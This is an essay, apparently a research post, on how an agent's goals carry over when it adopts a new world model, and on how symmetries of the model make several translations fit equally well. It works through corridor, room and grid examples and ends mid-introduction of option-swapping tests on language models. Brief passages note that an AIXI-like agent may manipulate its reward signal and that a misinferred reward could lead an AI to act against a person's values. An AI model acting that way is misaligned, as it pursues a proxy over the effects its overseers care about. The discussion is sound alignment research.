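# Symmetries of world models and the translation of values

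## World models, utility functions and their symmetries

When an agent replaces its picture of the world with a better one, it has to work out what its old goals mean in the new picture. De Blanc (2011) gives a small example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. Presumably it should still stand at the right end, though de Blanc allows that, with some stretching, one could also defend the fourth position from the left, where the agent had believed the right end to be. The other three positions seem wrong.

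The agent's world model of the corridor is a set of possible states, with rules for how the state changes when the agent acts and what the agent observes in each state. Some authors, including de Blanc, call this an "ontology". The agent may not be able to see its state directly. The two middle positions in the corridor look alike, so the agent has to infer from its steps which one it occupies. A utility function assigns a number to each state, or to each whole history of states, to measure how good it is for the agent. Here the number is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

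### When the model changes

The utility function assigns values to the four positions of the old corridor but not to the five positions of the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent still has its goal, but the goal may not be well defined in the model it now believes, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves this. It needs a translation, a map between the states of the two models that carries the utility function from one to the other. De Blanc uses a computer to search for the map that lets each model most closely reproduce the other. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later defined a more abstract version, a "linear ontology translation", which is roughly a linear function that turns one model's description of any case into the other model's description of the same case.

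The corridor is a mild crisis because the new model still contains something that is obviously a right end. De Blanc's harder example is an agent schooled in classical physics that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term "ontological crisis" for cases like this, in which the objects we value are absent from "better" models of the world. They add that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the ones that contain tables and chairs, so people, who never defined their values in terms of quarks, can keep those values when physicists change their minds about quarks. But they acknowledge that models at different levels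 do not line up perfectly, and that they cannot yet explain what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes radically.

In the temperature example, the agent looks for a counterpart of its old goal and finds none. In other cases, the new model contains several states that correspond equally well to the one the agent wanted. This happens when a model has symmetries.

### Symmetries of a square and of a small world

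The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) defines symmetry as invariance under a group of transformations. For example, one can turn a square with corners A, B, C and D, in clockwise order, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or flip it over its vertical or horizontal centre line or either diagonal. After any of these eight moves, the square fills the same outline and neighbouring corners are still neighbours. Only these eight of the 24 possible rearrangements of the corners do this, because A can go to any of the four corners, B must then go to one of the two beside it, and that fixes where C and D go.

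The eight moves form a group, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*. Any two moves in succession amount to one of the eight. In a sequence of three moves, combining the first two before adding the third gives the same result as combining the last two and doing them after the first. One move, the identity, changes nothing, and every move has an inverse that undoes it. The order of the moves can matter, though. A clockwise quarter turn followed by a left-right flip leaves A where it started, while the flip followed by the turn sends A to C.

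Now suppose the corners of the square are four rooms, with a passage along each side, and an agent is in one of them. The rooms look the same from inside, and the agent's only action is to leave by one of the two doors at random. This is a world model with four states. An automorphism of a world model is a one-to-one map from the set of its states onto itself that preserves everything in the model. If an action leads from one state to another with a certain probability, it must lead between their images with the same probability, and a state and its image must produce the same observations. (Such a map between two different models is an isomorphism.) *Symmetries and Invariances in Classical Physics* (Brading and Castellani, 2007) quotes Hermann Weyl's description of automorphisms as the transformations that "leave all structural relations undisturbed". All eight moves of the square are automorphisms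 of the four-room model.

Small additions to the model remove many of these automorphisms. If the agent has an extra action that always takes it clockwise, the flips no longer qualify, because they turn clockwise into anticlockwise, but the four rotations remain. If room A is painted red instead, only the identity and the flip over the diagonal through A remain. With both additions, only the identity is left. De Blanc's corridor also has only the identity, which is a large part of why the example has such an easy answer. The corridor's ends look different, and although its two middle positions look the same, a step left reaches the left end from only one of them.

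The orbit of a state is the set of all states that the symmetries can turn it into. In the plain version of the four rooms, all the rooms belong to a single orbit. With A painted red, there are three orbits: A alone, C alone, and B together with D. Different orbits never overlap because the symmetries form a group. The identity turns each state into itself, so every state is in its own orbit. If a symmetry turns one state into another, its inverse turns the second back into the first. Two symmetries applied in succession make another symmetry, so if one state can turn into a second and the second into a third, a single symmetry turns the first into the third.

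A utility function U is invariant if no symmetry changes the value that it assigns:

U(gx) = U(x)

for every state x and every symmetry g, where gx is the state into which g turns x. In other words, U has one value throughout each orbit. A function that gives 1 to room A and 0 to the other rooms is not invariant in the plain model. The only invariant functions there give all four rooms the same number, which might suggest that an agent in a symmetric world has nothing left to want. But the suggestion depends on how bare the model is. Place two identical lamps in two different rooms and there are six arrangements, four with the lamps in neighbouring rooms and two with the lamps in opposite rooms. These make two orbits, so an agent can want the lamps to stand opposite each other, and its utility function is invariant even though it prefers some arrangements to others.

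### Laws, states and descriptions

"Symmetry" can mean a property of a world's laws, a property of a particular state of that world, or a redundancy in how someone describes the world. These three meanings are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for a utility function. The consequences follow from the definitions above; the physics literature on symmetry does not deal with utility functions.

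A snowflake is the usual example of a symmetric state. *Symmetry and symmetry breaking*, in The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science (2003), notes that a perfect snowflake looks exactly the same after a turn of 60 degrees but visibly different after a turn of 90 degrees. If a transformation g turns a state x into itself, then x and gx are the same state, and no utility function can give them different values. However, the entry counts two states as indistinguishable only with respect to the properties specified as relevant. In a model that tracks each water molecule individually, the 60-degree turn moves all of them, producing a different state.

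A chair has no such symmetry, since anyone can see when it has been turned to face the other way. The laws that govern it are still symmetric, because they favour no direction in space, and a chair free of outside influences behaves the same way whichever way it faces. Brading and Castellani explain that a symmetry of a law turns each history the law permits into a history it also permits, generally a different one. So a symmetry of the laws is not by itself a reason for a utility function to be invariant, and someone who wants the chair to face the window is not making an error. An automorphism of a world model is stricter than a symmetry of the laws, because it must also preserve the observations. If an onlooker can see the chair, turning it is not an automorphism of the onlooker's model.

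For redundancy, take a surveyor who decides to measure all heights from a zero point ten metres lower. Every number on the map goes up by ten and no hill moves. The two maps describe one landscape, and a utility function that rated the landscape more highly after the change would be responding to the notation. Here invariance is compulsory, whatever the agent happens to value. (Physicists call this kind of latitude gauge freedom.)

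We cannot tell from the mathematics of a transformation whether it is like turning the chair or like moving the zero point. Brading and Castellani distinguish a passive reading of a symmetry, on which we describe one course of events in two coordinate systems, from an active reading of the same symmetry, on which we describe two different courses of events in one coordinate system. Choosing between these readings is easy for the chair and the map, but harder when a transformation affects everything in the universe at once, as when we add the same velocity to every body in Newtonian mechanics. Ehrenfels (2025), in *The Epistemology of Equivalence*, describes a symmetry as leeway to alter the quantities that a theory posits without making any observable difference. Many philosophers conclude that the altered quantity corresponds to nothing in the world, but Ehrenfels thinks that this conclusion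 generally has to wait until someone has reformulated the theory without that quantity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a symmetry may be a sign of redundancy in our descriptions or of real properties, such as absolute position, that we cannot detect. The distinction matters for an agent's goals. A preference between two states is a mistake if they differ only in how we describe them. If the difference is real but undetectable, the preference is peculiar but still concerns something real.

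### What predictions cannot settle

A small change to De Blanc's corridor makes it symmetric, a case De Blanc does not consider. Suppose that the agent can no longer tell left from right. It can step forward or turn around, and it sees only whether there is a wall directly in front of it. Its state consists of its position and the direction it faces. Reflecting the corridor end to end reverses both, but every prediction stays the same, because the same sequence of moves still brings the agent up against a wall at the same moments. The reflection is therefore an automorphism, but the programmer's utility function still assigns 1 to the right end.

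As before, the corridor then grows from four positions to five. One translation matches the new right end with the old right end. Another matches the new left end with the old right end and swaps the directions accordingly. Both translations preserve the agent's predictions equally well, but they send the agent to opposite ends of the corridor. The same can happen in any model with a symmetry. If one can map the model onto itself without changing any prediction, then no prediction, however accurate, can determine which of the mapped states the old utility function referred to.

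De Blanc wants a translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. This is sensible because an agent may learn its new model from experience and number the states in any order. In the symmetric corridor, however, only the labels distinguished the two ends, so the translation cannot use the fact that one end was always called "right". A scratch on one of the end walls would help if the agent could see it and both models included it, because the reflection would then change what the agent observes.

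A difference the agent can never detect can still matter, because the programmer may be able to detect it. For example, there may be a door behind the right-hand wall that the agent has to keep shut by standing there, even though the agent has no sensor for doors.

An agent that valued only its own percepts would avoid the problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, tries to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel. Two states that an automorphism exchanges lead to the same percepts with the same probabilities, so an agent like AIXI expects the same reward whichever state is actual. De Blanc mentions this approach as a way around ontological crises in general but finds it unsatisfying. People who build an agent care about its effects on its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

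Any other agent has to resolve the ambiguity, and the steps have a natural order. The first is to find the model's symmetries and count the rival translations they generate. The second is to test whether the utility function is invariant under those symmetries. If it is, translations that differ only by a symmetry of the old model give the same result, so the agent can use any of them. If it isn't, the next step is to ask whether the symmetry is exact, and whether the symmetric states are two situations or two descriptions of one situation. These questions should be answered before choosing a treatment, such as merging each orbit into a single state. The treatments must then handle harder cases: preferences about one of several identical things, about oneself in a world with duplicates, about experiences that could trade places, and about goals to be transferred from one neural network to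 another. The agent still has to act after this, sometimes by choosing between options that are interchangeable in its model.

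## Counting the translations that fit equally well

Counting rival translations requires an exact measure of how well a translation fits. De Blanc proposes one for models with finitely many states, but concedes that it is ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It is still precise enough to show where rival translations come from and how many there are.

### De Blanc's method

In de Blanc's models, the next state depends on the agent's command and the previous state, while the sensor report depends only on the new state. Both relationships may be probabilistic. A model consists of a transition matrix T for each command and one sensor matrix A. Each column of T lists the probabilities of the states that may follow a given state. Each column of A lists the probabilities of the possible reports in a given state. De Blanc assumes that the old and new models share the same commands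 and reports, because these are fixed properties of the agent's body.

A translation φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. It runs from new to old because the agent's utility function U is defined on the old states. To evaluate a new state, the agent takes the expected utility of its possible old counterparts. This gives a utility function on the new model, written U∘φ (first apply φ, then U).

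De Blanc places three requirements on φ. φ must not depend on how the states are labeled. If the two models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. An agent has little reason to switch to an isomorphic model, but de Blanc includes the second requirement as a special case of the third.

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones. The paper writes this map as φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so we call it ψ. Let T₀ and A₀ be the old model's matrices, and T₁ and A₁ the new model's. To predict a command's effect in the new model using the old one, we translate the current state with φ, apply T₀, and translate the result back with ψ. This gives the matrix product ψT₀φ, read from right to left, which should be close to T₁. Likewise, φT₁ψ should be close to T₀.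 The sensor reports are the same in both models and need no translating back, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀.

"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero if p and q agree and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. Let D stand for the sum of the divergences over all the columns of two matrices. The score of a pair of maps is then

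Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sum Σ runs over the commands, and a lower score is better. (The formula displayed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions of the matrices disagree. The sensor terms above follow the paper's text.)

De Blanc's program looks for a low score by hill climbing. It starts from random maps and improves them step by step until it gets stuck, possibly at a map that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. On the corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four, the program found several such local optima. This is the best φ from ten runs:

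| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the two corridors match, and the new central cell is about equally likely to correspond to either of the old middle cells. The old goal was to stand in old cell 4, so U∘φ is the bottom row of the table. The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor.

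De Blanc observes that one can go from one model to the other and back and "nearly recover" the starting point. This is true of the ends of the corridor, and the old model's two middle cells return to themselves about 85% of the time. The new model's central cell does so only about 28% of the time, because no cell in the old model corresponds to it. This does no harm here, since the agent places no value on the middle of the corridor.

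### Why symmetric translations tie

The definition of the score settles what happens when a model has symmetries. Let g be an automorphism of the old model, and write g also for the matrix that rearranges the states accordingly. Since g preserves the dynamics and the observations, gT₀g⁻¹ = T₀ for every command, and A₀g = A₀. Now take any pair of maps φ and ψ, and replace them with gφ and ψg⁻¹. In other words, apply the symmetry after translating into the old model, and undo it before translating back. None of the terms in the score changes:

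- The first transition term now contains ψg⁻¹T₀gφ. Since g⁻¹T₀g = T₀, this is still ψT₀φ.
- The second compares T₀ with gφT₁ψg⁻¹, which is φT₁ψ with its rows and columns rearranged by g. The same rearrangement leaves T₀ as it was. So the sum contains the same pairs of numbers as before, in a different order.
- The first sensor term contains A₀gφ, which equals A₀φ.
- The second compares A₀ with A₁ψg⁻¹. This is A₁ψ with its columns rearranged, and the same rearrangement leaves A₀ as it was.

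The translations φ and g∘φ fit exactly equally well, whether φ is good or bad. But using g∘φ makes the new utility function U∘g∘φ instead of U∘φ, which can be a different goal if U isn't invariant under g. A symmetry h of the new model produces ties in the same way, between φ and φ∘h. A cleverer measure of fit would not help, because the argument applies to any score that compares the models' predictions and ignores the order in which the states are listed.

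This also means that de Blanc's first two requirements cannot both hold for a single map unless the model's only automorphism is the identity. Suppose a rule takes two isomorphic models and returns one map φ. Under the first requirement, renumbering the old states should change φ only by that renumbering. If we renumber them by an automorphism g, φ should therefore become gφ. But g leaves every entry in the old matrices the same, so the rule receives the same input and has to return the same φ. Therefore gφ = φ. By the second requirement, φ is an isomorphism, so we can cancel it, which leaves g equal to the identity.

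The third requirement has the same problem. If gφ = φ, then each new state is as likely to correspond to x as to gx, so the match is far from one-to-one when x and gx are different states. A rule could return the whole set of tied maps, but that wouldn't determine a goal. De Blanc's program would return one of these maps, depending on its random starting values.

### Counting the rivals

Two isomorphic models have as many isomorphisms between them as either model has automorphisms. This follows from a theorem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, in which Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) study decision problems that several agents face together. They ask how agents that trained separately can cooperate when they share no labels for the parts of the problem, so they need a definition of "the same problem with different labels". The theorem states that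 if f and f′ are both isomorphisms from one problem to another, exactly one automorphism of the second problem turns f into f′. That automorphism is the reverse of f followed by f′. The proof uses only the fact that one can reverse and combine isomorphisms, so it also applies to de Blanc's models.

Not all of these isomorphisms give different goals. Two automorphisms g and h lead to the same utility function if U∘g = U∘h, which is the same as saying that gh⁻¹ leaves U unchanged. So the automorphisms fall into batches that yield the same goal, and each batch has as many members as there are automorphisms that leave U unchanged. This gives a rule for isomorphic models:

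number of rival utility functions = (number of automorphisms) ÷ (number of automorphisms that leave U unchanged).

Suppose an agent stands at one of five boxes. Its only command takes it to one of the five at random, and all the boxes look alike to its sensors. The utility function U assigns 1 to two boxes and 0 to the other three. The agent then relearns its model from scratch and renumbers the boxes. Any matching of the old boxes with the new ones preserves every prediction, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 isomorphisms. Rearranging the two valued boxes among themselves and the other three among themselves leaves U unchanged, and there are 2 × 6 = 12 ways to do this. The rule therefore gives 120 ÷ 12 = 10 rivals, one for each way of choosing two boxes out of five.

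The number of translations that fit equally well depends on how the agent values the five boxes. If one box is worth 2, another is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, there are 20. If all five have different values, there are 120. If all five have the same value, there is only one, so the agent has no ambiguity to resolve.

When the models aren't isomorphic, the rule gives only an upper limit on the number of rivals that the old model's symmetries generate, because φ may not keep old states distinct, and different old goals can then become the same new goal. Symmetries that only the new model has may add rivals.

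### The corridor with a weaker body

The only automorphism of De Blanc's original corridor is the identity, so the rule gives one utility function. The different reports at the two ends are enough to exclude a reflection. The fixed commands would also exclude it on their own, because a reflection turns the matrix for "left" into the matrix for "right".

With a weaker body, the agent has only the commands "stay" and "step to a random neighbour", and at an end it has only one neighbour. Its sensors report only "end" or "middle". The reflection now preserves both transition matrices and the sensor matrix, so there are two automorphisms. Only the identity leaves the old utility function unchanged, so 2 ÷ 1 = 2 translations fit equally well. One puts the goal at the right end and the other puts it at the left.

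We can check the tie by calculating the scores when the corridor grows to five cells. Let φ match the cells as in de Blanc's result, with probabilities of exactly one half for the new central cell. Let ψ match the ends, and send each old middle cell to its new counterpart with probability 3/4 and to the new central cell with probability 1/4. This pair of maps scores about 5.93 with natural logarithms. The reflected pair scores the same and sends the agent to the opposite end. An even mixture of the two scores worse because it doesn't distinguish between the ends. A program that minimises the score therefore has grounds to choose one of the pairs over the mixture, but the score doesn't determine which pair.

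The answer to the original corridor problem therefore rests on the assumption that the agent's commands and sensor reports keep their identity. Treutlein and colleagues instead allow isomorphisms to rename actions and observations as well as states. In one of their examples, two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Any rearrangement of the nine equal levers preserves the problem if it is the same for both agents, and so does exchanging the agents, which gives 2 × 9! = 725,760 automorphisms. If the levers' names were part of the structure, as de Blanc's commands are, only the identity and the exchange of the agents would remain.

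If we allow renaming in de Blanc's original corridor, the reflection becomes an automorphism again, one that exchanges the ends, the commands "left" and "right", and the two end reports. This could matter in practice when someone replaces an agent's sensors or motors, a case de Blanc leaves open. If the agent doesn't know which of its new commands corresponds to the old "left", it again has two rival translations, even though the corridor hasn't changed.

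Large models would also pose a practical problem, since one has to find the automorphisms before counting them. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the automorphisms of their decision problems is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels.

### When the goal itself is uncertain

The counting rule assumes that we know U and only have to translate it. If we must first infer U from a person's judgements, the ambiguity can be much larger. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes this ambiguity exactly. It supposes that a person rates an AI system's behaviour by adding up the features that seem to be present, each weighted by how much the person likes it. We know the ratings and what the person believes about each case, and want to find the weights. Two sets of weights fit the same ratings if their difference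 adds nothing to any rating. The remaining ambiguity consists of all the changes that such differences make to the true value of what the AI system does.

In one example from the paper, an evaluator rates four blocks of code, one of which contains a security hole that the evaluator overlooks. The correct utility function and one that rewards security holes then fit the ratings equally well. Adding a fifth block, with a hole that the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier block.

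The weak-bodied agent's corridor makes a useful comparison, though the paper does not consider it. Suppose that a person values the right end at 1 and the left end at 0, sees only the sensor reports, and takes "end" to mean either end with equal probability. The person then rates "end" at 1/2. From this rating we can infer only that the values of the two ends add up to 1. They could be 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. Infinitely many pairs of values fit, whereas translating a known utility function left only two candidates, because a symmetry can move values between states but can't change them. Another difference is that the range of possible errors in the paper's setting is the same whatever the person's true values are, while the number of rival translations depends on U.

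Research on translation between models is often about whether a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (2025), for example, considers two agents that agree about what they expect to observe but explain it with different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's, and these conditions tolerate approximation errors. In a symmetric world, the problem is instead that an agent has more than one good translation.

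### Armstrong's generalised models

De Blanc's maps connect models that have the same commands and sensors. Changes of theory in science are often messier, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels may seriously contradict each other. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a much more general framework for such cases. Each of his "generalised models" has a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. A world is an assignment of values to all the features, and the model gives each world a probability.

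A map between two generalised models is a relation that lists the compatible pairs of worlds, one from each model. A world may have several partners. In the basic version, for any set of worlds in either model, their partners in the other must have at least as much total probability. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links between worlds, with none gained or lost. He proves that if a relation meets this condition, there is an underlying model with the features of both models, which assigns probabilities to the linked pairs and agrees with each original model about that model's own features. This underlying model need not be unique.

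When an agent adopts a more detailed world model, Armstrong requires its new utility function to agree with the old one wherever a new world has an old counterpart. Often several utility functions meet this requirement. Suppose that all the objects an agent has met are either red, smooth cubes or blue, furry eggs, and that its goal is to have many red objects. In a model that also tracks shape and texture, counting red things, counting smooth things and counting cubes all agree with the old goal so far. They no longer all agree when the agent meets a red, furry cube. Armstrong calls this "splintering" and suggests that the agent should then act conservatively or ask a human. Rival utility functions that come from a symmetry are harder to notice, because no object the agent meets will ever make its predictions favour one of them.

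Symmetries produce rival translations in this framework too. Suppose the old model has two equally likely worlds, a and b, and the new model has two equally likely worlds, a′ and b′. There are two isomorphisms between the models. One pairs a with a′ and b with b′, and the other pairs a with b′ and b with a′. But Armstrong's condition admits any relation that contains at least one of these pairings, and seven relations do. One of the seven links every old world with every new one, and it lets the underlying model divide the probability between the two pairings in any proportion. If a is worth 1 and b is worth 0, the expected value of a′ can then be anything from 0 to 1.

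Armstrong also wants to cover cases in which one of the models is wrong, such as the move from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. For these cases, Armstrong loosens the conditions on the relation and defines a "length" that measures how much the two models' probabilities would have to change for the relation to meet the basic condition. This length plays a similar role to de Blanc's score and has the same limitation. If a symmetry of the old model preserves all its probabilities, applying it before the relation leaves the length unchanged.

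The main objection to the framework is that it doesn't determine which relations should count as legitimate maps. Armstrong lists six possible conditions, ranging from an empty one, which allows any relation, to a one-to-one match between worlds of equal probability. When the models disagree, it is unclear what a relation means, because it can no longer be a list of worlds that might both be actual. Even an ordinary update on evidence, which eliminates some of the old worlds, fails every condition except the empty one unless the relation is read backwards. A relation also records only whether two worlds are compatible, while the models assign probabilities. Until someone settles which maps to allow, little can be proved about them, including whether a given way of updating a model is safe for the agent's goals.

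One suggested repair is to replace the relation with a joint probability distribution over pairs of worlds, which must reproduce each model's probabilities. This would add the missing information about likelihood to the map, although it may not work for models that assign probabilities to only some sets of worlds. It would still allow the rival translations that come from symmetries. In the two-world case, a distribution that always pairs a with a′ reproduces both models' probabilities, and so does one that always pairs a with b′.

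## Testing whether a utility function respects the symmetries

Before choosing between translations that fit equally well, it makes sense to test whether the old utility function is invariant, because the choice may not matter. For a finite model, the test goes as follows:

1. List generators of the symmetry group. These are a few symmetries from which one can build all the others by doing one after another.
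2. For every state x and every generator g, compare U(gx) with U(x). If they always agree, U is invariant and there is nothing more to do.
3. Otherwise, split U into its average over each orbit and a remainder.
4. Check whether the remainder changes any choice the agent might face.

Generators are enough because if g and h both leave every value alone, so does h followed by g: U(ghx) = U(hx) = U(x).

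Take the four identical rooms in a square, with two identical lamps in two of them. A quarter turn and the flip over the diagonal through A and C generate all eight symmetries, so testing U on the six arrangements of the lamps requires 12 comparisons instead of 48. Suppose U is 6 if the lamps are in A and B, 2 if they are in any other pair of neighbouring rooms, and 5 if they are in opposite rooms. The quarter turn moves the lamps from A and B to B and C, and the value drops from 6 to 2, so U fails the test.

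The orbit average of U is

Ū(x) = (1/|G|) Σ U(gx),

where the sum runs over all the symmetries g and |G| is the number of them. Starting with the lamps in A and B, the eight symmetries produce each of the four neighbouring arrangements twice, so Ū = (2 × 6 + 6 × 2)/8 = 3.

| Lamps in | U | Orbit average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| B and C | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C and D | 2 | 3 | −1 |
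| D and A | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| A and C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B and D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The average Ū is invariant, and the remainder U − Ū sums to zero over each orbit. No other split of U has both properties. Averaging the rival utility functions U∘g∘φ over all symmetries g gives Ū∘φ, so they differ only in the remainder.

In this example, the remainder changes the agent's choice. An agent that can put the lamps in any two rooms would pick A and B if it used U, but opposite rooms if it used Ū. If U gave A and B a value of 4 instead of 6, U would still fail the test, but the agent would pick opposite rooms with either function. The remainder would then matter only when opposite rooms weren't available.

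Sometimes the remainder can't affect any choice at all. Suppose that the symmetries leave the agent's commands and observations as they are, and that the agent initially considers all the states in an orbit equally likely. Nothing it does or sees can change that, because the dynamics and the observations treat those states alike. The expected value of the remainder is therefore zero under every plan. Consider the weak-bodied agent in the four-cell corridor, which can't see which end it is at. U is 1 at the right end and 0 at the left, so Ū is 1/2 at each. If the agent has no idea which end is which, it should stop at the first end it reaches, whether it uses U or Ū. But if someone tells it that it is starting at the left end, U gives it a reason to leave and Ū doesn't. (It could recognise the right end when it got there, because it would have taken an odd number of steps.)

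### Invariant rankings

The test compares the numbers that U assigns, but choices between outcomes that are certain depend only on how U ranks them. A ranking is invariant under g if x is at least as good as y exactly when gx is at least as good as gy. In a finite model, this requirement is equivalent to the test's, even though it doesn't directly compare x with gx.

Suppose that a ranking of states is complete (it compares any two states), transitive, and invariant under g, and that for some n, applying g n times returns every state to itself. Then x and gx must be equally good. If gx were better than x, then by invariance g²x would be better than gx, g³x would be better than g²x, and so on up to gⁿx. By transitivity, gⁿx would be better than x, which is impossible because gⁿx is x. The same argument rules out x being better than gx, and because the ranking is complete, the only remaining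 possibility is that they are equally good.

Both assumptions about the ranking are necessary. Without transitivity, an agent could prefer each of three rooms in a ring to its anticlockwise neighbour. A one-third turn preserves this ranking, but the agent isn't indifferent between any two rooms. Without completeness, an agent could decline to compare mirror images, which is different from judging them equally good.

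In a finite model, every symmetry eventually returns each state to itself, because it can be undone and there are only finitely many states to visit. Infinite models are different. On an endless line of positions numbered by the integers, a shift one step to the right never brings a position back. An agent that thinks further right is better has an invariant ranking, because shifting two positions equally doesn't affect which is further right. But it prefers gx to x everywhere. If U(n) = n, the shift adds 1 to every value, so U fails the test. An orbit average doesn't help, because the orbit is the entire line and its values have no average. (Similar problems arise with infinite populations.)

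This failure is harmless because translations that differ by a shift give utility functions that differ by a constant, which doesn't change any choice, even between gambles. The ranking of positions alone wouldn't guarantee this. U(n) = n³ ranks the positions in the same way, but it makes the agent indifferent between position 0 and an even chance of −1 or 1. After a shift, the agent compares position 1, worth 1, with an even chance of 0 or 2, worth 4 on average, and prefers the gamble. For an agent that faces uncertainty, the test is whether each symmetry g has constants a > 0 and b such that U(gx) = aU(x) + b for every position x.

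### A hand and a button

Symmetry can also help when we have to infer the utility function from a person's ratings. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré work through an example in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A two-by-two grid contains a hand that can move and a button that can't. Each can be in any of the four cells, including the same one, so there are 16 states. The hand starts diagonally opposite the button. An AI system then takes three actions, each of which either moves the hand one cell or presses. A move into a wall does nothing. The person's true utility function gives one point for each press when the hand is on the button.

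The person sees the grid only from below, so they can tell which columns the hand and the button are in but not which rows. They see presses but not the commands that move the hand. If several histories fit what they saw, they treat them as equally likely and give the expected number of points as their rating.

The eight symmetries of the square move the hand and the button together and change the directions of movement to match. Up to symmetry, there are only three states: the hand and the button are in the same cell, in neighbouring cells or in diagonally opposite cells. The 80 combinations of a state and an action reduce to 11 kinds. Lang and Forré assume we know that only presses can earn points, but not where they do. They then compare three models of the person:

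- In M1, the person thinks in terms of the 11 kinds, so there are three unknown numbers: the values of a press in the same cell, in a neighbouring cell and in the opposite cell.
- M2 distinguishes all 80 combinations but requires the reward to be invariant, which again leaves three unknown numbers.
- M3 distinguishes all 80 combinations and doesn't require invariance, so a press can have a different value in each of the 16 states.

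Three ratings are enough to find the reward in M1 and M2. Let s, n and d be the values of a press in the same, neighbouring and diagonally opposite cells. If the person sees three presses, the hand never moved, so the rating is 3d. If the hand stays in its column during the first action and then presses twice, the first action could have been any of three commands. Two of them run into a wall and the third moves the hand next to the button, so the rating is (4d + 2n)/3. If the hand stays in its column, then moves to the button's column, and then presses once, the rating is (2n + s)/3. These fractions come from counting the possible histories, but the paper's argument relies only on each rating introducing one new unknown. The person's actual ratings are 0, 0 and 1/3, which give d = 0, n = 0 and s = 1.

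In M3, these ratings no longer determine the reward. If we add 1 to the value of a press in a state where the hand is next to the button, and subtract 1 in that state's top-to-bottom mirror image, every rating stays the same. The changes cancel because each history has a mirrored history that looks the same from below, and the person considers the two equally likely. We can also add and subtract 5, and then an AI system that maximises the inferred reward would sometimes press the empty cell beside the button, because it expects 5 points there and only 1 on the button. The mirror reflection sorts the 16 states into eight pairs, and we can make the same change to each pair, so at least eight numbers remain undetermined.

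M2 is useful because it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that M1 can. A designer who doesn't know which concepts the person thinks in can therefore keep a detailed description of the states and require the reward to be invariant. But this works only if the person doesn't care about the orientation of the scene. Lang and Forré consider that assumption reasonable here, but the ratings can't confirm it. If the person valued a press on the button at 3/2 in the top row and 1/2 in the bottom row, their ratings wouldn't change. M2 would fit the ratings perfectly and still give the wrong utility function.

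### Favouring invariant utility functions

Thomas Colthurst has suggested building a preference for symmetry into how an agent translates its goals. When several new states correspond to one old state, their average value must equal the old state's value. Among the utility functions that satisfy this condition, the agent picks the one most probable under a prior that favours smooth, simple functions that are invariant under any symmetry compatible with the agent's actions. Suppose the new model splits an old state worth 1 into two mirror-image states. Values of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 would all satisfy the averaging condition, but the preference for symmetry selects 1 and 1.

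That seems sensible, because nothing in the old goal favoured either of the new states. But the proposal doesn't help with the symmetric corridor. If each new position corresponds to exactly one old position, the averages already determine every value, so the prior has no effect. One could relax the requirement about averages, but then the agent would change its goal just because its model is symmetric. Colthurst does not think a model can supply such preferences by itself. The designer has to give the agent both a good utility function and good preferences about which utility functions to adopt.

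The main reason not to force invariance on an agent is that its model may be missing something. The agent in the corridor has to hold a door shut at the right end but can't sense doors, so its utility function fails the test under reflection. Averaging would give each end a value of 1/2 and remove the agent's only information about the door.

A failed test could mean that the utility function depends on an arbitrary label, or that the model lacks a feature that matters. Before changing any values, it helps to ask the programmer what makes the two states different. If the programmer points to a door, adding it to the model breaks the symmetry, and the original utility function passes. If the programmer can say only that one end is the right end, it is less clear that there is anything to preserve.

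### Swapping the options in a language model's choices

Researchers have run a version of this test on language models. They give a model two options, labelled A and B, and ask it to reply with one letter. Swapping the options doesn't change their content, so a model that chooses by content should pick the same option in both orders, unless it is indifferent.

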